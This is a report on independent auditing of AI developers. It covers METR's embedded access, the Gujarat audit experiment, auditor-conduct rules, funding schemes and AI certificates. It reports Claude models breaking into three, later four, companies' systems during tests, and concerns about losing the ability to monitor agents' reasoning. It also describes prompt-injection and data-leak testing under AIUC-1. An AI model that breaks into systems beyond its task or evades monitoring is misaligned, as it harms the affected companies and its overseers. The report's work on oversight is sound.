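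METR published its own conditions on 14 October: private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about limits on access and redactions. A day later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models.

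Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It may require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly question them without revealing what they cover. That is a considerable improvement on OpenAI's terms for the summer pilot. But Anthropic offers it only to some evaluators, because it is developing three levels of access:

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator may publish |
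|---|---|---|
| 1 | A narrowly defined investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More information | Its findings without approval, subject to redactions it can challenge in public |
| 3 | Employee-like access | Much the same as level 2 |

METR is at level 3. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at level 1 and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication rights after this review. The public has much less reason to rely on a level-1 report, because Anthropic could block the publication of an unwelcome one.

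Charnock and colleagues recommend a stricter standard, under which evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affects their conclusions. The company would have to give reasons for refusing a request for information. A named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and evaluators would take serious unresolved concerns to the board. METR's terms at Anthropic meet some of these requirements. The ban on seeing the models' design may be a problem, particularly if a risk depends on how a new model works internally.

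#### The Claude incidents

METR is also investigating a set of incidents at Anthropic. In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, after a mistake gave the models access to the open internet. It found these cases by reviewing 141,006 test sessions. Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that the company later found it had missed a set of sessions, which included a fourth incident, from January. Counting the sessions before the review might have revealed that some were missing.

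Anthropic engaged METR for an initial eight weeks, which the two could agree to extend. Reuters reports that METR would have broad access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that employees could share confidential information with it. Both terms are broader than OpenAI's were in August. The eight weeks would have ended in early November, but on 5 December the latest work on METR's home page still included no report on the Claude incidents. Until METR publishes one, what is known about the number of incidents and their causes comes from Anthropic's own account.

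### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outsiders depend on a company's employees to tell them which records exist and what they mean. On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation.

According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites 'significant breach of trust'* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that talking to METR was part of his job, and that nobody told him what he had said or when, or put anything in writing. He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety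 organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denies. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees adds that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described in their letter. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. In the same statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them. It did not describe the breach, saying it generally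 keeps employment matters private.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Both sides therefore seem to accept that such contacts played some part. They disagree about whether the researchers broke a rule and whether that was the real reason for the dismissals. No outsider has published a review of the evidence. OpenAI's silence doesn't settle the question, because a company may have good legal reasons not to discuss a dismissal but would also stay silent if its reasons were poor.

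Whichever side is right, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they say to an auditor. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. If OpenAI's account is right, written rules would make a future breach easier to prove, and if the researchers are right, the rules would protect people who answer an auditor's questions honestly. Private interviews, one of METR's conditions for embedded work, would also help protect them.

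### METR as evaluator and auditor

METR does both evaluation and auditing. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on its own tests of AI models, from GPT-4 in 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, alongside its reviews of developers' risk assessments. METR did twelve of the fifteen in partnership with the developer and the other three, all on Chinese models, without any company's involvement. In May 2026 it also published the Frontier Risk Report, its own assessment based on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

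Having the same organisation test models and review companies' claims isn't necessarily a problem, because people who test models know how tests go wrong. Few other organisations could have made sense of the Hugging Face transcripts in six days. The risk is that METR ends up reviewing its own work when its opinion on a company's claim relies on its earlier measurements. That happened in its review of Anthropic's February report, where METR accepted the conclusion partly because of its own tests of Opus 4.6.

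METR also has an interest in good relations with the companies it examines. It takes no fees from them for these assessments, but they supply access and free use of their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It also promotes a way of assessing AI companies in which developers would work with METR. AFP reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, which addresses the concern about money but not the one about personal ties.

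Giving the work to more organisations would reduce both the dependence and the self-review. Greenblatt had a different employer, but he was working for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, so his part in it did not provide a second opinion. For Opus 4.6, another laboratory could have run its own tests of whether the model could automate research.

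## Who should choose, pay and supervise the auditor?

Unlike METR, most auditors will have to charge for their work, and usually the company they examine chooses and pays them. The best evidence on whether this arrangement matters comes from pollution audits in India, where four economists changed who chose and paid the auditors, then had other people remeasure the pollution.

### The Gujarat experiment

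Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, began requiring environmental audits in 1996 because the regulator's own inspections seemed to have failed. Each year, plants with high pollution potential had to hire a private audit firm. The auditors visited in three seasons, measured the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed an inaccurate report.

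Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Taking all the required readings at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors must have skipped some and invented the numbers.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system for two years, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

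- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits came unannounced.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

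The researchers measured accuracy by subtracting the college's reading for each pollutant from the auditor's, then dividing by the standard deviation (the typical spread of the readings) so that they could average across pollutants. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel when averaged, so the formula mainly penalises auditors whose readings are consistently too high or too low.

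Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also visited plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. The results for dust and soot were striking:

| Plants with a reading just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | According to the auditors | According to the repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, the auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the dust limit, while the colleges found that 59% were. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system reduced such false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but did not end them, as the 39% in the table suggests.

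In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself and test whether the new system had attracted more honest firms. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at plants where the pool paid them.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution measured at all the plants. Average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the average effect,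 which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings, though they believe those readings were genuine.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat checks, an auditor can collect a generous fee and still take a bribe. If plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even to an auditor who expects checks. And an assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements still has a reason to make them up.

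The Gujarat experiment is an imperfect guide to AI auditing. A second team can repeat a pollution reading with the same instrument at the same pipe, and rerunning a sample of a model's tests is a similar check. But repeating a measurement can't check a judgement such as METR's that a model poses a low risk, although a second auditor could review the same evidence. The Gujarat regulator could also impose penalties that plants feared. The researchers themselves assigned the auditors and paid them with money raised for the study, so the experiment doesn't show how well a permanent public body would resist pressure from industry.

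### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade the securities they sold, including bundles of risky home loans. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bank that didn't get the top grade, AAA, from one agency would go to another. Investors relied on the grades, and when the housing market collapsed, the securities lost their value before the agencies downgraded them. The agencies were separate companies with a government designation, but neither safeguard was enough to prevent this.

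Two studies give more direct evidence that money affected the ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of two teams inside one agency. The team that monitored existing securities judged them more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

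AI developers have a similar choice today, since the Frontier Model Forum leaves outside assessments to its members' judgement. In the earlier invented example, the evaluator was tempted to lie because an honest report would cost it future fees. If someone other than the developer assigns the work, the developer cannot take those fees away. The evaluator then has little to lose by reporting honestly, and even a small chance of being caught lying makes honesty the better choice. A developer could still offer a bribe, so somebody also has to check the auditor's work.

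### Rules for the auditor's own conduct

AI evaluators have started to write rules for themselves. In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, SecureBio and AVERI, founded the AI Evaluator Forum. Its first standard, AEF-1, written by Conrad Stosz and colleagues in 2025, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, the evaluator needs at least open-ended access to question the model, enough time and computing power to explore and repeat tests, and control over the methods and the presentation of results. Brundage and colleagues add that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and bans payment that depends on the result.

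SecureBio has published how it applies the standard. It asks for funding to cover its costs in some company engagements and refuses money in others, and it discloses which in each public report. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to conceal unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

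The contract an evaluator accepts determines how far such rules hold. For example, SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish anything from its review of Anthropic's risk report. SecureBio's rules cover model assessments, so they may not apply to a document review. A reader who knows the rules could easily expect SecureBio to have more freedom than it does.

Most of the other safeguards come from accounting:

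- **Recusal.** Under AEF-1, anyone who holds shares in the evaluated company, or whose immediate family does, should stay out of the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues would apply this only to lead auditors and let others take part if they disclose their holdings, because many experts on frontier AI own such shares. Their version keeps more experts available, but a person with a large holding could do most of the technical work.
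- **Cooling-off periods.** Staff who move between an auditor and a company it audits have to wait before working on that company's audits. If a long wait would exclude too many people, Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of a developer work only on a narrow technical task under someone else's lead.
- **No selling advice.** American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want the same for AI, so that an evaluator who finds a fault can't also charge for repairing it. Otherwise its next evaluation would examine its own repair, and the advice might earn more than the evaluation did.
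- **A limit on any one client.** In other fields, auditors commonly start to worry when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees.

A limit on how much of an auditor's income can come from one client is hard to meet in an industry with so few leading developers. A firm that earned equal fees from five developers and had no other income would get 20% from each. To reduce each share to 10%, it would have to earn half its income from other work. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold.

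None of these rules changes who picks the auditor. Even if every evaluator discloses everything and holds no shares, a developer can still choose the most lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to make this harder, but they also want payment that doesn't come directly from the audited company.

### An auditor of auditors

After the Enron accounting scandal, a 2002 law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States. It inspects a selection of their audits and can punish poor work. Listed companies and brokers fund it through fees that the law requires.

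Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. It would set standards, accredit auditors, fine them or withdraw their accreditation, and publish analyses of the market. A government would approve its standards, but it would be a private non-profit, partly so that it could pay higher salaries than a government does. In its strongest form of inspection, a second auditor would get the same access and repeat the work. Repeating a whole audit would be expensive, but it resembles what the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and a supervisor could do it for a few audits chosen at random.

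Under the American model, the PCAOB supervises auditors, but listed companies still hire and pay their own. Duflo and colleagues mention that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but that the reform failed. An AI supervisor modelled exactly on the PCAOB would therefore make lenient auditors easier to catch but still leave developers free to look for them.

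### The pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues also propose to separate choice and payment. They write about independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies licensed or officially designated to check AI systems against set criteria. Several American states have begun to pass laws about them. In this report's terms, an IVO is mainly an evaluator, and the body that reviews its work is the auditor.

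Four principles determine who does what. An IVO's findings are evidence, and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide what to do about them. Separate bodies set the rules and apply them. Someone else oversees the body that applies the rules, and whoever pays for an evaluation does not control it.

| Body | Its job | What it stays out of |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Decides which uses of AI need an independent evaluation | Evaluating |
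| Standards-setting body | Defines what IVOs evaluate against and the best methods | Evaluating |
| IVO | Evaluates one system in one setting and reports what it finds | Approving its own staff and methods, and selling advice |
| Designation and oversight body | Decides who may work as an IVO, for which kinds of system, and reviews the work | Evaluating |
| Fund administrator | Collects fees from companies, and assigns and pays the IVOs | Deciding who qualifies as an IVO, and seeing the findings |

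The law would require companies to pay into the fund in advance, on a sliding scale. The proposal draws partly on the US Food and Drug Administration, which since 1992 has charged companies fees for reviewing their clinical trials. Kalkar and colleagues found voluntary funds fragile. Meta, for example, put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. The trust holds the members' contracts, which gives them some protection, but the board can continue only if Meta keeps adding money.

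The administrator would divide the fund into five accounts. The main one would pay for the evaluations themselves. The second would be a protected reserve for repeat tests and incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block its use. The other three would pay for shared methods and new evaluators, public reporting, and administration.

Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, business customers and an industry levy, but recommend none because there is little evidence to compare them. They think insurers deserve particular attention because an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. But that incentive covers only losses the insurer would have to pay, so a policy that pays out at most $100 million gives it little reason to examine the risk of a $10 billion disaster.

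*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, uses Germany's technical inspection associations (TÜV) as an example and urges governments to build trusted institutions before a first disaster forces them to.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Kalkar and colleagues give the example of a company that has built a school tutoring program on a frontier model. Most of the details below are invented, but the steps follow their scheme.

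1. The law lists the factors that make an independent evaluation necessary, such as the vulnerability of the people affected. A tutor for children qualifies, so the company pays its fee into the fund.
2. The administrator invites bids from IVOs that have a designation for AI in education. Each submits a plan stating the question, the exact version of the tutor, the pupils affected, the methods and the evidence it will need.
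3. Three IVOs bid, at $90,000, $120,000 and $150,000. A committee checks expertise, staffing and security before it looks at prices. The cheapest bidder has nobody who has worked with children, so the committee rejects it and chooses between the other two.
4. The tutoring company may object if it can document a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. It can't ask for a different IVO because it expects a kinder one.
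5. The IVO asks the company for records of lessons and the model's developer for details of its safeguards. The developer objects and offers a summary instead. An arbitration body decides whether the summary is enough, and its decision is binding.
6. The IVO runs the tests in its plan and records any extra ones separately. It finds that the tutor explains fractions well but often accepts wrong answers from pupils who insist on them.
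7. The fund pays in stages, for collecting the data, for handing over evidence that others can inspect, and for the final report. The fee is the same whatever the IVO finds.
8. The company corrects the fault and the IVO tests again. If the company disputes the finding, a panel of other IVOs examines it, at the expense of the protected reserve.
9. The company and the oversight body receive the full report. The model's developer gets the findings that concern its own system, and schools and parents get a public statement of what the IVO tested, the result and its limits. Each school then decides whether to use the tutor.

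If the developer had refused to supply the details even after arbitration, the IVO could have reported that there was not enough evidence to reach a conclusion. Without that option, a company could escape a bad result by withholding information. The finding covers only that version in that setting, so the company would need a new review if it moved the tutor to a newer model.

Months later, the oversight body might choose this evaluation for a quality review. The body would review a mix of random cases, high-stakes cases and those that had drawn credible complaints. If the IVO's conclusions lacked support, it would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and serious or repeated failures would bar it from new work.

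Unlike the Gujarat experiment, the scheme chooses evaluators by competitive bids instead of a lottery, which gives the administrator a better chance of finding the right expertise but also more room for favouritism. It also pays evaluators for following the plan instead of for accuracy. This is sensible where the true answer is hard to establish, but it makes the later reviews more important, and Kalkar and colleagues do not say what share of cases the oversight body should examine. With a published share, like Gujarat's 20%, evaluators would know what to expect.

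Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations active in AI evaluation, which might well receive money from a fund like this. Most of the bodies in their scheme do not exist yet, and a small tutoring company could reasonably ask why it needs so many. The scheme would exempt uses where a company's own tests or existing rules are enough, so the burden depends heavily on which uses lawmakers exempt.

### Objections

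#### Too few qualified people

Assigning auditors works best when there are many to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety, including about 15 to 20 people at Apollo Research and 21 to 50 at METR. If only two organisations can test a model for deception and one has a conflict of interest, the administrator has only one left to assign.

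Several measures could ease the shortage of evaluators. A lead auditor can bring in specialists, and Brundage and colleagues would also train academic researchers, who have many of the skills and might welcome the income. The fund could give grants to new evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues would designate each IVO only for particular kinds of work, so a small firm that understands classrooms would not need to know about cyberattacks. All of this takes time, and a law that required many audits at once would probably produce many bad ones. The shortage is a good reason to begin with fewer evaluations, but a weaker reason to let developers choose their evaluators, since they would be choosing from the same short list.

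#### The same social circles

A fund can't do much about friendship or shared opinions. Kalkar and colleagues quote work by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the developers' staff, and warn of an intellectual "monoculture". *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay by a writer from the campaign group ControlAI, goes further, arguing that evaluation organisations are not independent of AI companies, whatever they claim, and that their work shifts the burden of proof away from those companies.

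An evaluator who has spent years warning about AI may have the opposite bias and be too quick to see danger in an ambiguous transcript. Kalkar and colleagues therefore oppose paying evaluators more for finding more failures. They want evaluators to record their plans before testing starts and link each finding to its evidence, so that someone with different opinions can check it. They also suggest a method from forensic science, where laboratories sometimes mix test cases with known answers into an examiner's ordinary work. An oversight body could do the same with transcripts to see whether an evaluator's mistakes favour one side.

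The Gujarat results are somewhat encouraging because the same firms reported more honestly as soon as the arrangements changed, although some psychologists had argued that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client. But those firms' conflict of interest was mainly financial. A researcher who sincerely shares a developer's view of the risks is already reporting what they believe, so similar changes might not affect their conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a good way to measure conflicts of that kind.

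#### Dependence on computing

An evaluator may choose its own tests and still need someone else's computers to run them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examined twelve African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, and the roles of ten government institutes in three joint testing exercises. Evaluators who designed a test but did not control its computing, funding, data and access to models were at most partly independent. In one 2025 exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running the models.

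This finding is partly true by definition, because the paper counts the ability to run and repeat tests as a necessary part of independence. Still, a grant that nobody can withdraw early does give an evaluator more freedom than free credits that a company can cancel. METR depended on OpenAI in this way when it used the company's models for free during the Hugging Face investigation.

A pooled fund could pay for computing, and a law could require developers to grant access on fixed terms. But an evaluator would still have to run a secret model on machines the developer controls or approves, unless the developer handed over the model's files. Money alone can't remove this dependence on the developer, and protected hardware, as in the Gemini pilot, only reduces it.

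#### Capture of the supervisor

If companies can no longer choose their auditors, they have more reason to influence whoever does. Brundage and colleagues would give the supervisor several sources of funding and a board with many members from outside the AI and auditing industries. Several governments could appoint and remove board members so that no single government dominates the supervisor. Kalkar and colleagues would have a public body approve the fund's budget and fees, and an independent auditor examine its accounts every year.

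Their scheme still places the fund administrator inside the designation and oversight body, although under separate governance. A government or company that gained control of the larger body might influence both which auditors qualify and which get the work. Two unconnected organisations would be safer but cost more to run.

A supervisor can also fail through neglect. Before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator thought the audits so unreliable that it reviewed them mostly as a formality, and an industry group sued to abolish them because nobody acted on the reports. This neglect would be easier to notice if the supervisor published how many reports it reviewed and what it did about the bad ones.

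### Public or private auditors

Governments could avoid some of these problems by doing the audits themselves. A public auditor doesn't depend on fees from a client, and a legislature can give it the power to demand records. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in early 2026, far more than any of the non-profits had. But governments change, and a new one may cut an institute's budget or want it to favour the country's own AI companies. Kalkar and colleagues also note that limits on public salaries make it hard for governments to compete with AI companies for staff.

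In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Merlin Stein and colleagues compared audit arrangements in nine industries to decide how public bodies and private firms should divide the work. They recommend that public bodies be directly involved in the most safety-critical evaluations, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings, because the information is sensitive and mistakes could have serious consequences. Private firms under public supervision could handle reviews of governance and security, as well as tests that need only a model's ordinary interface. They estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the European Union or the United States might need hundreds of public staff for this.

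The split makes sense for a test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because the questions may be dangerous and few private firms should hold them. It makes less sense for the tutoring program, since a government institute has no special knowledge of classrooms and would probably take months to reach it. Public staff can also be poor auditors. Gujarat turned to private firms because public inspections had been disappointing, and those firms did no better until someone other than the plants they audited chose them, paid them and checked their readings.

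## What does an AI certificate certify?

In most industries, the company that wants a certificate chooses and pays the certifier, much as Gujarat's plants once chose and paid their auditors. As a safeguard, other organisations check the certifier. AI companies have begun to obtain certificates under this system, but buyers can easily misread them, because a certifier may have examined the company's procedures, its paperwork or the AI system itself.

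### From test to certificate

Imagine a scheme under which a coding assistant earns a certificate if it solves at least 70% of 500 programming tasks. Three organisations would normally take part:

1. A testing laboratory runs the tasks on a named version of the assistant and reports a score of 72%.
2. A certification body reviews the report, decides whether the assistant meets the scheme's requirements and issues the certificate. It may later check that the product still qualifies.
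3. An accreditation body vouches for the laboratory and the certification body, but not for the 72%.

ISO and IEC publish standards for the organisations that do this work:

| Standard | Who follows it |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes or services |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that certify management systems, meaning the way an organisation runs some part of its work |
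| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems, which must meet these requirements as well as those of 17021-1 |

None of these standards sets requirements for an AI system. Those requirements come from the certification scheme, and under ISO (2012) almost anyone can own a scheme, including a government, a trade association or the certification body itself. An accredited body can therefore competently apply weak requirements. Some schemes test the product only once, while others also examine the supplier's quality management and later test samples from the factory and the shops.

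Accreditation lets people in one country rely on a certificate from another. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* say that Schellman, which certified Amazon's cloud business, has accreditation from the American body ANAB. ANAB belongs to the International Accreditation Forum, so every country with a member in the forum recognises Schellman's certificates. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* says that BSI, the British standards company, has accreditation from American, Dutch and British bodies for the same kind of work.

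### Who may decide on a certificate

Under ISO/IEC 17065, nobody who took part in the evaluation may review it or decide on the certificate, although one person may both review and decide. In the standard, "evaluation" includes choosing what to examine as well as examining it, so the rule also excludes someone who only read the vendor's design documents.

European Accreditation (2019), the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, advised that an employee who only watches an audit, perhaps to supervise the auditor, may review the report afterwards. An observer who offers the audit team advice or an opinion has taken part and may not review it. European Accreditation's *Participation of clients in the committees in charge of decision* (2021) allows a committee to award certificates but bars the certifier's clients from sitting on it, even to balance the interests represented.

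The standard also restricts the advice a certifier may give. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17065 Sample Checklist* (2021), from an American accreditation body, counts helping to design, implement or maintain a certified product as consultancy. If a scheme covers the client's management system, the certifier may not advise on that system or carry out the client's internal audits.

These rules reduce self-review but don't remove it, because the reviewer and the evaluator may work for the same firm, which wants to keep its client. The Common Criteria scheme for security products gives the two jobs to different organisations. The reviewer also depends on what the evaluator wrote down. ICC's *Trust but verify* describes the decision on a management system as the only point where anyone at the certifier other than the auditor makes a technical judgement, and calls it "the last firewall".

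### Certificates for managing AI

Anthropic, Google and AWS all hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems. The standard covers areas including a company's AI policies, how it assesses risks and who is responsible for what. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, auditors first review the management system's documents and design, then return to check whether it works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with yearly checks. AWS first obtained one in November 2024, for four AI services, and passed its first yearly check in November 2025 with no findings.

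If the developer with the 72% score applied for this certificate, the auditors could ask whether it has a procedure for testing models, who approves the results, and whether staff followed the procedure for a few recent releases. They would not rerun the 500 tasks or judge whether 72% is correct or good enough. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* states that the standard does not mandate specific AI controls. Two certified companies could therefore accept very different levels of risk, as long as each assessed its risks and followed its own procedures.

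Companies describe the certificate in different ways. Anthropic (2025) said it independently validates that the company has a framework for identifying and reducing risks, which is close to what the auditors check. Google (2024) told customers that the standard "certifies that Gemini has been developed, deployed, and maintained responsibly". This is a much stronger claim, because it presents a finding about how Google manages AI as a finding about a product. Certifiers tend to be more careful. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* (2024), which covers Google's cloud security under another standard, warns that an assessment based on samples gives no assurance about the organisation's performance.

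### One company's certificate

Automation Anywhere, a Californian company, sells software that automates office work. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) records that A-LIGN, an American certifier, decided on 21 October 2025 that the company's AI management system met ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate runs until 21 October 2028. Its scope is wide:

- all the company's AI-based software and services for customers, including AI agents
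- the company's own models, and other developers' models that it reaches through Microsoft, Google and Amazon
- the parts of the Amazon and Google clouds where the company runs its software
- staff in engineering, product management, customer support, legal, purchasing and human resources, all at one site in San Jose

A buyer could reasonably conclude that A-LIGN looked at how Automation Anywhere manages its AI products as a whole, rather than at a minor internal project. But A-LIGN names no model version and gives no test results. Where Automation Anywhere uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft, the certificate covers how it manages that use, not how OpenAI built the model. A-LIGN also refers to the company's statement of applicability, which lists the standard's controls that the company has decided apply to it. A buyer would need that list to know what the auditors checked against.

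A-LIGN adds that the certificate shall "in no way imply" that the company's products, processes or services are certified, and forbids the company from putting the certification mark on its products.

A certificate to the same standard can cover something far narrower. The Danish company Auditdata's *Certificate* covers its use of AI in developing software, consulting and running the business. Both firms can truthfully advertise ISO/IEC 42001 certification, so a buyer usually learns more from the certificate's scope than from the standard's number.

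### Certificates for AI products

Even a product certificate may involve no testing. UL Solutions, an American company best known for certifying electrical goods, announced its first certificates for AI products in March 2026, for an energy management system from Qcells and a smart-building platform called Omniconn (UL Solutions, 2026). The requirements, known as UL 3115, include transparency, security and human oversight. In UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), chief scientist Robert Slone said that staff currently do this work entirely by reviewing documents that the customer submits. He also spoke of testing how a system responds under different conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a review of documents alone.

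UL chooses the requirements and may write them if none exist for a product. Under UL Solutions' *Service Terms* (2026), a customer may not state or imply in advertising that UL is "endorsing or certifying the Product", even after the product has received a certificate. UL limits its liability to the fees the customer has paid.

AIUC-1 does involve testing. It is a certificate for AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending messages or making payments with little human supervision. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched it in 2025. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks:

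1. The company chooses which agent to certify, and AIUC looks for gaps between its safeguards and the standard.
2. AIUC works with the company to close the gaps, which can include technical changes.
3. AIUC attacks the agent with test scenarios, for instance by hiding malicious instructions in a document it reads or trying to make it leak data.
4. An outside auditor examines the evidence and judges whether the agent conforms.

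AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and a new audit takes place each year.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board (an international body of financial regulators), uses an example to show how testing and auditing fit together. Suppose a bank fears that its agent will pay an unauthorized refund. An auditor can inspect the evidence that a safeguard against this exists, including the settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, the limits on each transaction and the log of past payments. A separate test tries to get the agent to make a forbidden payment, because a limit that looks correct in the settings may still fail. The bank then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

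| | ISO/IEC 42001 | UL 3115 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the certificate is about | How an organisation manages AI | One AI product | One AI agent |
| Who tests the system | Nobody, as part of certification | Nobody, as of May 2026 | AIUC |
| Who examines the evidence | The certification body's auditors | UL Solutions | An outside auditor, such as Schellman or BSI |
| Who issues the certificate | The certification body | UL Solutions | AIUC |
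| How often someone checks again | Yearly | Yearly | Tests every quarter, audit every year |

Of the three, AIUC-1 offers by far the most relevant evidence for a buyer worried about what an agent might do. Its separation of roles is weaker than it looks, though. AIUC writes the standard, tests the agent and issues the certificate, while an outside auditor examines the evidence between testing and certification. ISO/IEC 17065 would require different people to test the agent and decide whether to certify it. The self-review in the second step, where AIUC helps fix the agent it then tests, would also be hard to reconcile with ISO/IEC 17065.

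An auditor's accreditation may not cover every certificate it audits for. Schellman has ANAB's accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, but its authority to audit for AIUC-1 comes from AIUC. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional approval, lists Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind among the other approved auditors. These are established firms, but AIUC approves them and its certificate depends on their reports.

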